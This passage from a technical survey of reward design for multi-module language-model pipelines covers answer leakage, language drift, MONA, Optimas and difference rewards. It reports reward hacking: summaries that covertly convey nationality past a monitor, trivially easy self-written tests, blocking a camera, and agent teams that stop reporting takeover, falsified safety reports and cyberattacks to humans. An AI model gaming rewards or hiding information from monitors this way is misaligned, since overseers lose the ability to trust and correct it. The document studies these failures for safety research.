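The base model had scored 0.659 on the same probe before any of this training, so the supervised stage probably taught the reader to follow its passages, and reinforcement learning then undid much of that. Cao and colleagues suggest that relying on memory helped because the retriever sometimes returned the wrong passage. If so, the advantage was probably modest, since the right passage was often available. A modest advantage would also explain why the reader changed more gradually than the decomposer.

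In another probe, Cao and colleagues gave the reader an unrelated passage, so it should have declined to answer. It still answered correctly 18.7% of the time, which they take as confirmation that it had learned to answer from memory. But the base model scored 20.5% on this probe, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning created the habit.

### Why checking the final answer does not prevent it

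Developers often prefer rewards that a program can verify, such as a match with a reference answer, because a model cannot earn them with an answer that only looks good. But the program checks only the final output. Two runs that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward $R$, whether the solver worked the answer out or copied it from a sub-question. An accurate check can even reinforce copying, because copying a correct answer then reliably earns the reward.

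Cao and colleagues respond separately for each pipeline to the possible objection that a more accurate pipeline is simply better. For the pipeline with the reader, their main concern is that an answer from memory may be out of date, as in the earlier price-list example. The swap probe approximates what happens when the documents change, which an outcome metric computed on the old documents can't show.

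For the decomposer, they argue that leakage defeats the purpose of dividing the work, which was to run several solvers in parallel, use cheaper ones, and let people check each step. They add that the accuracy gain may not hold with a different solver or a different kind of question.

The point about parallel work is weak for this pipeline. Its plain sub-questions refer to earlier answers, so the solver has to answer them in order, but it can immediately answer one that already names Pecos County. The concerns about cost and checking are more convincing. The expensive model does work that the designer assigned to the cheap one, and an auditor who reads the sub-questions cannot see how the decomposer arrived at the names in them.

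### When the language itself changes

The decomposer's leaks were in readable English, but earlier work on joint training had already found that the words modules exchange can lose their ordinary meanings. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two small translation models in sequence. The first translated French image captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had already learned translation from transcripts of talks.

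During joint training, the French–English model's reward was the log-probability that the English–German model gave to the correct German caption. The English-German model learned at the same time to predict that caption from whatever English it received. No part of the training scored the English, although Lee and colleagues had reference captions with which to measure it. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference:

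| Training on the captions | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded only for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both models, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both models, with added rewards for fluent English and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

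Rewarding only the German output raised the final score by about 8 points and more than halved the English score. Training the English–German model alone produced about 6 of those 8 points, so most of the gain did not require any change in the English. The remaining 2 points are not much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.48.

The last two rows show that adding rewards for the English message improved both scores, so better German did not require damaging the English. The added rewards came from a language model trained on other English text and from a model that matched captions to images. The information from these models may account for part of the improvement.

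In one case, the French–English model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained the word "child". No training text used the word that way, but the English–German model had learned to translate it as "Kind", the German for child. A different English–German model would presumably have translated "punk" literally.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a general version of this point for another pair of jointly trained models. One model describes a language model's internal activations in English, and the other reconstructs the activations from the description. If the first model consistently replaces some words with others and the second reverses the replacement, the reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the English at face value gets a different account of the activations.

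Such private codes do not always develop. Denamganaï tested two published writer-reader pairs by comparing each reader with an outside reader that had never trained with that writer. The outside reader did no worse than the original in the pair built for Qwen2.5-7B. In the pair built for Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better with the writer's descriptions on some tests, which indicates that the writer and reader had developed their own conventions.

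Drift can also affect the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning on final answers sets no limit on how far this reasoning can move from human language, whereas supervised training on written examples does. The proof shows that drift is possible, but not that it will happen in a given case.

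They then trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with five seeds for each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they gave other models parts of it without the question and had them guess the answer. The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from different supervised runs were. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that each reinforcement-learning run changes the reasoning in its own way.

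They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers the final answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that always gives the best answer counts as having drifted without limit, even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. The theorem therefore does not show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy.

### Up to nine agents with one reward

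*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained whole teams of agents on a shared reward. Every agent is a copy of the same 120-billion-parameter model. One copy acts as chief executive, hires up to eight specialists and writes a description of each one's role. The agents share files and a message board, and they can read each other's full record of work, including their reasoning.

Training adds up the rewards all the agents earn on a task and gives the same credit to every word any of them wrote. The agents also lose reward for faulty tool calls and for using fewer specialists than their budget allows, so team size is weak evidence of whether teamwork is useful to the model. The time limit for each task rose from two hours to just over five during the 200 training steps.

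The teams began to divide their work differently. In 15 environments where they built software from scratch, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. The share of opening plans that split the code by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote most of the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Across training as a whole, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Similar changes appeared on benchmarks outside the training set.

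A lead engineer mainly did direct production work, despite its title. It made twice as many tool calls for that work as other specialists did, and 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs. Other specialists read its record 15 times as often as they read a peer's.

Not all of these changes are role drift. No designer had fixed the roles, and Zarov and colleagues wanted the model to learn how to divide the work. If a chief executive hires a tester instead of a third programmer, no module has departed from its assigned job. Role drift would occur if, for example, an agent hired to test the code began writing it instead. To detect this, a probe would have to compare each specialist's work with the description it received when it was hired.

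The agents' reasoning also became more telegraphic, with fewer articles such as "a" and "the" per 100 words, although the decline was not steady. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the model was saving time under the limit. Teammates can read this reasoning, so the change affects what agents pass to each other as well as their private notes. But dropping articles is a much milder change than calling a child a punk, and the messages that Zarov and colleagues quote from late in training are in ordinary English.

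The most worrying change concerned what the agents told people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200, in three simulated scenarios with 30 runs per version. Agents could take control from a human committee, sign a falsified safety report, or join other agents in a cyberattack. They almost never did any of these things. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers in the safety-report scenario refused to sign at every stage. Reports to humans changed much more:

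| Scenario | Measure of reporting | Step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | Runs in which an agent raised a concern with an independent inspector | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Falsified safety report | Engineers who refused to sign and told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | Runs in which an agent told the evaluation team | 77% | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

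Reporting fell and stayed low in two scenarios. It recovered in the falsified-report scenario, where the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$). The agents mostly still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, though this fell to 70% at step 200. In the last three tests, the agents that pressed for the attack ran on a different version of the model, but reporting had nearly vanished before that change.

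Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team. Their experiments do not isolate this cause. The time limit or any further reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, and they did not compare the team with a lone agent trained on the same tasks with the same computation. The recovery in the safety-report scenario is also hard to explain by missing rewards alone, since it happened without any new reward for reporting.

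## What changes when no module is rewarded for later results

The decomposer for MuSiQue learned to put answers into its sub-questions because it was rewarded when the solver answered correctly. Developers can remove that incentive and still use reinforcement learning if they reward each module only for its own step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the main experiments on this idea in *MONA*, which proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They designed it for a single agent that acts in several steps, but two of their experiments also work as two-module pipelines, in which one step writes a text and the next uses it.

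MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step when the high reward requires at least two steps. The leaking decomposer is an example, since naming Pecos County in a sub-question earns nothing until the solver uses it.

### Three training objectives

Suppose that each module $k$ in a pipeline of $K$ modules earns a reward $r_k$ for its own step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the module's configuration $v_k$ to maximise this reward plus all the later ones:

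$$\max_{v_k} \mathbb{E}\left[r_k + \gamma r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots + \gamma^{K-k} r_K\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant rewards less weight. Setting it to 0 leaves the one-step objective:

$$\max_{v_k} \mathbb{E}[r_k].$$

If $r_k$ measures how well the module met its local specification, this is local tuning. Its weakness is that $r_k$ may contain no information about what the later modules need. MONA therefore splits the reward into an immediate part $r_k^I$ and an approval part $r_k^A$:

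$$\max_{v_k} \mathbb{E}[r_k^I + r_k^A].$$

Approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the output will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a team that spends weeks on research, but must not look at what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, the reward hacking returned.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA can both produce behaviour that takes the future into account. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds early steps that lead to higher reward later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA rewards a step for its future usefulness only if the overseer can foresee it.

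Approval also differs from a local specification because an approver judges whether a query looks like a good way to reach a correct answer. An approver who knows that the correct answer is New Zealand might therefore approve "Angry Birds New Zealand release", even though it breaks the query writer's contract.

In other cases, the approver catches a fault that the specification misses, such as a retriever returning three copies of the same passage. Approval can therefore reflect more of the pipeline's purpose than the specification does, but it holds each module to its assigned role less strictly.

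If the overseer predicts the measured reward too well, MONA can learn to exploit loopholes in that reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for that reward, whether or not the reward has a loophole. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step makes sense as a way to do the task, rather than whether it will lead to a high score.

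### The incentive that MONA removes

Farquhar and colleagues state the main safety argument as a theorem about incentives. In their diagram, arrows run from an action to the state it produces, and from each state to its rewards and to the next state. The learner has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path of arrows from its action to a reward used to train it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts all later rewards, so these paths run through every later state. MONA counts only the current step's rewards. According to the theorem, a MONA learner has an incentive to control the state and rewards of its own step but not those of later steps, while an ordinary learner has an incentive to control all of them.

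A MONA learner still has an incentive to control some rewards, including the approval for its current step. It can therefore gain by making a useless output look useful to the overseer. But it gains nothing by setting up a later module to do something the overseer did not foresee.

The proof treats each step as a separate decision. In the language model experiments, however, the same model performed both steps, so training on the second step could also change how it performed the first. Under MONA, such a change would be a side effect, because the first step's output receives no reward from the second step.

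### A summariser and a decider

In the loan experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. The designer does not want the applicant's nationality to affect the decision.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications to create an incentive to use nationality. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. After the flips, they assigned one nationality to every accepted applicant and another to every rejected one. Cash flow therefore predicts the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality 100%.

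A separate, frozen copy of the model rates from 0 to 10 how far the summary discusses or hints at nationality, and the summariser's reward falls by a tenth of that rating. The decision earns 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so the best average reward without nationality is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$.

Ordinary training and MONA used exactly the same step rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the decision also reached the summary. Farquhar and colleagues regard the monitor's score as a form of approval, but it is narrow enough to count as a score for a local specification. The reward scheme implies the following credit for three kinds of summary, if the decider makes the best use of each and later rewards are not discounted:

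| Summary | Monitor's score | Average decision reward | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves nationality out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Openly bases its advice on nationality | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Carries nationality unnoticed by the monitor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under ordinary training, the unnoticed leak earns 0.6 more than the neutral summary. Under MONA, the two earn the same, so training pushes neither towards the leak nor away from it.

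The results fit this calculation. Across five random seeds per method, ordinary training produced nearly perfect decisions, while MONA reached about 0.4, the best score possible without using nationality. The monitor rarely penalized either method's summaries, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality affected the decisions by swapping it in each application and leaving everything else the same, including the correct decision. The score fell sharply after ordinary training and hardly changed after MONA. Ordinary training had produced summaries that conveyed nationality to the decider without the monitor detecting it.

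This leak seems to have developed in two stages. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the trained decider's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the leak did not yet depend on a convention between the two steps. The trained decider's advantage then grew, which suggests that the two steps had adapted to each other, much as the translation models did with "punk" and "Kind".

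The experiment is less informative about whether the monitor helped. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the summariser earned a reward for discussing nationality. The ordinarily trained model still passed nationality on without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The monitor's score was also almost constant in the main runs, so the summariser had little to learn from it under MONA. Its neutral summaries may largely reflect how the model wrote before training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reward from the later step caused the leak, but weaker evidence that the local specification would correct a summariser that leaked from the start.

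### Tests that are too easy

In the second experiment, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores each test on whether its input is valid and its expected output is correct, but does not check whether the tests together cover the problem. The code's reward depends mainly on the share of these tests it passes, with a small penalty for length.

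A suite of ten identical tests can meet this local specification perfectly. Under ordinary training, such a suite also makes the second step easier, and the model learned to exploit this. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list.

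Farquhar and colleagues ran ten seeds for each method and also scored the code on tests kept out of training. Ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than MONA, but its code did worse on the held-out tests, even though both methods' own tests had been scored in exactly the same way.

The size of MONA's improvement depends on an unusual prompt. Gemini had already been trained extensively on similar problems, so Farquhar and colleagues made room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to easy tests, but there was little room for MONA to improve the model.

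As in the loan experiment, the local score did not distinguish the good output from the bad one. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded those tests for their effect on the next step. A developer could make the specification safer by requiring tests that cover different parts of the problem.

Both experiments also show that adding local scores to a final reward is not enough to make training local. The ordinarily trained models also received step scores, but still learned to sacrifice the purpose of the first step for success in the second. In a reply to a reader of the blog post, Shah distinguishes the choice to score individual steps from the choice to use later rewards to train earlier steps.

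### Unlearning a trick over many steps

Farquhar and colleagues used a toy grid world to study longer sequences. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects the box and ends the run. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and get twice the reward.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for this task. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera to earn extra reward in 91.5% of cases. Those trained with MONA did so in 0.0% of cases and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

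These agents might have behaved well only because they never discovered the trick. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by starting from an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as teaching the intended behaviour from scratch.

Here the approval was based on the calculated value of each position to an agent that does the task correctly. It therefore favoured the intended behaviour, whereas the narrow scores in the language-model experiments were the same for good outputs and undetected bad ones.

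Such exact approval is rarely available outside a toy world. When Heath replaced it with the predictions of trained classifiers, the best run still showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have failed because it had too little training rather than because the approval was poor.

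### What a module can still get away with

MONA does not stop a module from gaming the reward for its own step. In the programming task, the code written in the second step can check for each test input and return the expected output without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw the model do this, although the penalty for long code made it a poor strategy under the final reward scheme.

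The MONA paper argues that gaming within one step is usually easier to detect and less dangerous, because the system has fewer ways to affect the world or interfere with its own evaluation. This argument depends on where the developer draws the boundary between steps. If the summary and the loan decision counted as one step, the decision's reward would again apply to both, and MONA would no longer remove the incentive to leak nationality.

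Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that a module will not leak. A step that sets up a later exploit might happen to look best to the overseer, or earn the same reward as a harmless step. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of exploits. They expect accidental exploits to be much less dangerous than those that training searches for, because harmful strategies that look good are hard to find by chance.

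The experiments show that ordinary training can cause these failures, but a developer cannot use them to estimate the risk in a typical pipeline. Farquhar and colleagues built the environments to make reward hacking easy to observe, and they say in their blog post that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to do so. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and one model filled both roles.

An experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this during training but then went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the learning setup, which had longer runs and updates from more than one agent.

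### Goals that training did not ask for

Another objection is that a module could develop goals about later results even if its training never rewards those results. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this argument in an essay about an earlier version of the idea, and later added MONA to the essay's title.

The version that Byrnes discusses comes from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes "process-based" systems as ones rewarded for plans that people approve of, and "rarely or never" for the outcomes they achieve. Shah confirms in the comments on the MONA blog post that MONA is the same idea as in Byrnes's essay.

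Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, imagines a capable AI that thinks for a long time before proposing each step. To earn approval, it has to predict how an auditor will judge the proposal. Because the auditor cares about the likely consequences, the AI's own expectations about the future help it predict the score. Training may then reinforce a preference for certain future results, because that preference usually leads to proposals the auditor likes.

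Byrnes accepts that training will remove any goal that makes the AI give up reward now for something later, but points out that a goal about later results need not reduce the AI's reward during training. As long as the proposals that serve this goal are also ones the auditor approves, each reward strengthens the goal. The goal and the auditor's approval may conflict only in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could take a harmful step before it is corrected.

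Byrnes nevertheless agrees that the method solves the narrower problem of rewarding an AI for harmful actions that nobody noticed. Byrnes and Karnofsky still disagree about how much that achieves. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Karnofsky accepts that unintended goals could still arise, but considers trouble from them "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Karnofsky also gives significant weight to the possibility that such goals never become a serious problem under this kind of supervision.

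In a further comment, Karnofsky suggests that accidental links between the reward and unwanted goals may do less harm under process-based supervision than under outcome-based training. Byrnes agrees that this may be true, but replies that a method can be safer than outcome-based training and still not be safe. Byrnes wants a positive reason to expect the AI not to have dangerous goals, and would look for one in methods that act directly on its motivations.

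Short-sighted rewards might also produce short-sighted goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a model that cares only about the reward credited to its current action, and suggests that developers could use MONA to encourage this. Such a model would struggle to seize power, since one action is rarely enough. But it might still cooperate across separate actions if, at each one, it expected to benefit, and the essay presents arguments that such cooperation would be difficult as little reassurance.

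None of these arguments comes with an experiment that measures a model's goals after MONA training. Byrnes also assumes a particular design for future AI, centred on reinforcement learning, and warns that the conclusions may not apply to language models.

The objection applies only if a module does a lot of thinking within one step. A query writer that produces a single line has little room to plan, although it can still learn to mislead its judge. An agent that works for hours on one assignment is much closer to the case that worries Byrnes, especially if the developer inspects and rewards only the finished work.

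## Module scores that are learned from final results

Approval given in advance requires an overseer who can foresee what later modules will do with an output. A developer who can run the pipeline can instead try many outputs of a module, record the final results, and train a model to predict which outputs lead to good results. The prediction then serves as the module's score.

This is an outcome-derived local reward. Scoring a new search query takes only the question and the query, as with a local specification. But the scoring model learned from final results what counts as a good query, so tuning on its scores still puts the module under outcome pressure.

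### How Optimas fits a local reward

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for pipelines whose modules need different sorts of tuning. When tuning the query writer, for example, Optimas samples two queries for the same question, runs the retriever and the reader on each, and compares the final scores. The query with the higher expected score becomes the preferred output $y_k^+$, and the other becomes $y_k^-$.

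Many such pairs train a local reward $r_k$, which a language model computes from the module's input and output. If $r^+$ is the local reward of the preferred output and $r^-$ that of the other one, training minimises the ranking loss

$$L_k = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred output's score rises above the other's. The aim is a reward that is aligned with the final reward $R$, which means that for any two outputs $y$ and $y'$ of the module,

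$$r_k(x_k, y) \ge r_k(x_k, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid y'].$$

Optimas then picks a module at random and tunes it on its local reward, using prompt search for prompts and reinforcement learning for weights. It keeps the new version only if the pipeline's final score rises on a small validation set. An accepted change can make the local rewards out of date, since a query that suited the old reader may not suit the new one. Optimas therefore collects a few new pairs and refits the rewards.

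Final results affect the module through both the fitted reward and the acceptance check. Wu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about how the pairs receive their labels, the best-fitting local reward in Optimas is a positive multiple of the expected final reward. Maximising it therefore gives the same module as maximising the final reward while the other modules stay fixed. They describe the whole procedure as coordinate maximisation, which raises one quantity by adjusting one variable at a time, so Optimas is a form of end-to-end tuning that adjusts one module at a time.

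### Results on five pipelines

Wu and colleagues built a pipeline for each of five benchmarks:

- **Amazon:** two small trained models summarise a shopper's session and the candidate products, and a third model predicts the next purchase.
- **PubMedQA:** two modules answer medical questions from abstracts, and two selectors choose which language model each of them uses.
- **STaRK-Prime:** one module scores biomedical records by their text and another by their relations, and an aggregator weights the two scores.
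- **HotpotQA:** a question rewriter, an information extractor, a retriever, a hint writer and an answer writer work in sequence.
- **BigCodeBench:** one module drafts code, another writes tests, and a third writes the final program.

The table compares Optimas with the strongest alternative in each case. Scores are percentages, and gains are relative.

| Pipeline | Test items | Before tuning | Strongest alternative | Optimas | Reported gain | Gain over strongest alternative |
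|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 | 21.21 | 21.89 (REINFORCE) | 24.24 | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 57.46 | 67.93 (LLMSelector) | 69.13 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| STaRK-Prime | 96 | 40.73 | 41.40 (DSPy) | 50.54 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 33.80 | 44.90 (DSPy) | 50.48 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 70 | 36.67 | 36.67 (no tuning) | 38.92 | 9.0% | 6.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas gains an average of 11.92% over the best baseline, but two of the five gains in that average are measured against a weaker baseline. For Amazon, they compare Optimas with the untuned pipeline, although REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning on the final score, did slightly better than the untuned pipeline. For BigCodeBench, they compare it with TextGrad, which rewrites prompts using written feedback from a language model, although the untuned pipeline did better than TextGrad.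 The average gain is about 10.6% when Optimas is compared with the strongest alternative on all five tasks.

Some of the gains come from very few test items. On Amazon, Optimas predicted the next purchase correctly for about three more shoppers out of 99 than the untuned pipeline did. On BigCodeBench, the improvement was fewer than two tasks out of 70.

The comparison with prompt optimisers kept the number of pipeline runs similar. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full runs per benchmark on average, DSPy 790 and TextGrad 800. On Amazon, Optimas used 120 runs for the first set of pairs, 100 for refitting and about 93 for acceptance checks. That budget allowed only one run per sampled output, so chance in the later modules could affect which output was preferred. Wu and colleagues also switched off DSPy's search for worked examples and let it change only the instructions.

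The HotpotQA result needs particular caution. In follow-up runs that varied the number of candidate prompts, the final F1 ranged from 19 to 30, below the untuned pipeline's 33.8 in the main comparison. One of these runs used the number of candidates and the amount of refitting data that Wu and colleagues list for their method, but it reached 28.2, compared with the method's 50.5 in the main comparison. The two sets of runs must therefore differ in some other way, and the follow-up figures don't help confirm the main result.

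### Predicting a result and judging a step

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the fitted rewards predicted which of two outputs would lead to the better final result. The rewards ranked 77.96% of pairs correctly on average, ranging from 65.28% on PubMedQA to 90.57% on BigCodeBench. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge and given 20 examples, ranked 49.52% correctly, no better than guessing.

This suggests that it is hard to predict a step's usefulness by reading it. Both outputs in a pair came from the same module, so they may have looked equally reasonable, and a particular later module may have reacted to them differently. An overseer giving the kind of approval that MONA requires would face the same difficulty. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer judge might do better.

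But the judge had to predict final results rather than check whether an output met a specification. A person can see that "Angry Birds New Zealand release" contains a candidate answer without knowing whether it will help the reader. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have judged compliance.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the two abilities more directly in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained models to score each step of a solution. For one version, they had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. For the other versions, the labels came from people or from a model judge that inspected the steps.

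They then used each scorer to choose the best of eight solutions, and separately to find the first wrong step in a solution:

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Accuracy of the chosen answers | F1 for finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The scorer that learned from final answers was the best at choosing answers but the worst at finding mistakes. The scorers differ only slightly in the accuracy column, and a majority vote among the eight solutions did better than all three, at 66.2. They differ much more in finding mistakes, where human labels gave the best result with less than a third of the data.

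A wrong step can still precede a right answer. When Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct answers, they found flawed reasoning in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, a set of school problems, and in 43.4% of those for the much harder Omni-MATH. *SCAN* (2025) explains that a scorer trained on a model's completions estimates that model's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. In a pipeline, the later modules take the place of that model, so a fitted reward for a query depends on what the current reader can do with it.

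Final results can still be useful as a second source of evidence. In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples where the model judge and the completions agreed on which step was wrong. This cut the training set from 3 million to 1.5 million examples and raised the F1 for finding wrong steps from 40.2 to 66.5.

A fitted reward can also pick up features of the outcome metric. In the HotpotQA pipeline, Wu and colleagues found that a local reward had learned to score short outputs higher, and the prompt tuned on it explicitly limited the output's length. They attribute this to F1, which penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "New Zealand", the reply "New Zealand" scores 1, but "It first launched in New Zealand" scores 0.5.

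Short answers may be what a user wants, and Wu and colleagues present the finding as a sign that people can interpret the rewards. But nobody had specified that the module should give short answers. If the outcome metric had rewarded complete sentences, the same procedure would probably have taught the module to write them.

### Private utilities and a shared goal

The alignment condition is much older than pipelines of language models. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer at NASA studied how to give many learning agents separate goals that would serve a common one. They called the common goal the world utility $G$ and each agent's own goal its private utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, their 1999 survey of the field, calls a private utility factored if the whole system benefits whenever that utility rises. A later paper, *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent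 Coordinates*, calls such a utility "aligned with G".

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define the property formally. If only agent $k$ changes its behaviour, then its private utility $g_k$ must rank the two situations in the same order as $G$:

$$g_k(z) \ge g_k(z') \;\Leftrightarrow\; G(z) \ge G(z').$$

Giving every agent $G$ itself meets this condition, but in a large system an agent can hardly tell how its own choice affected the total. Wolpert and colleagues therefore proposed the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. In its simplest form it is

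$$g_k(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-k}),$$

where $z_{-k}$ is the same situation with agent $k$ taken out. The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of the agent's choices unchanged. It does cancel much of the variation that other agents cause.

They tested this on a problem in which 168 simulated agents each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night is most valuable with six visitors, and $G$ is the sum of the seven nights' values. When each agent was rewarded with an equal share of its own night's value, which seems a natural local reward, $G$ fell over time. Agents rewarded with $G$ itself eventually found the best arrangement, but needed 6,500 weeks when all nights counted equally. Agents rewarded with the wonderful life utility learned more than 30 times as fast. In a typical solution, six agents came on each of six nights and the remaining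 132 came on the seventh.

Such rewards, now usually called difference rewards, are still used. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), simulated firefighting agents trained on them reduced a measure of burning to 20.9%, versus 26.6% under a shared reward. They also outperformed agents given a local reward for suppressing fire next to the flames in all eight pairs of runs.

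Researchers have also adapted the idea to language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) computes "role-specific rewards" from how the joint result would change if one agent were removed. The name could mislead a pipeline designer, because the reward measures an agent's contribution to the result, not whether the agent kept to its role.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replace one message in a team's record with sampled alternatives and run the rest of the team from each. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. In a chain of two agents, rankings of the alternatives based on four runs per message had a correlation of 0.69 with those from a more thorough test with 16 runs. A model trained to predict the final reward from the same runs reached 0.29. Running the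 later modules can give much more accurate credit than a learned prediction, but it takes more runs.

These methods solve a problem with shared rewards, which give little information about what each module did well. They suit the bar problem because the designer there cares only about the total, not about which agents end up in the crowd, but a pipeline designer usually also cares which module does which job.

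### Why an aligned reward favours the leak

The decomposer with two options shows how these aims conflict. Its solver succeeds 30% of the time with a plain sub-question and 90% of the time with one that contains the answer. Suppose Optimas samples one sub-question of each kind and runs the solver once on each. The leaking sub-question wins if its run succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The plain one wins with probability $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, and otherwise they tie.

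If Optimas discards the ties, 21 of every 22 pairs favour the leak. The ranking loss is then lowest when

$$\sigma(r_{\text{leak}} - r_{\text{plain}}) = \frac{21}{22}, \quad\text{so}\quad r_{\text{leak}} - r_{\text{plain}} = \ln 21 \approx 3.04.$$

Tuning the decomposer on this reward makes leaks more frequent. The tuned decomposer will tend to pass the acceptance check, because raising the share of leaks from 14% to 30% raises expected accuracy from 38.4% to 48%. Refitting the reward doesn't help, since the solver has not changed and still does better with the leak. The more direct method of Chen and colleagues also favors leaking. When it compares one sub-question of each kind, the leaking one scores 0.6 and the plain one −0.6, so better credit assignment only makes the advantage of leaking easier to learn.

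A specification that forbids sub-questions from containing answers would score the plain sub-question higher. But the alignment condition allows that only if the plain sub-question leads to a final result at least as good, and here it does not, so no local score can both satisfy the condition and enforce the specification. The conflict would disappear if the solver could answer plain sub-questions just as well.

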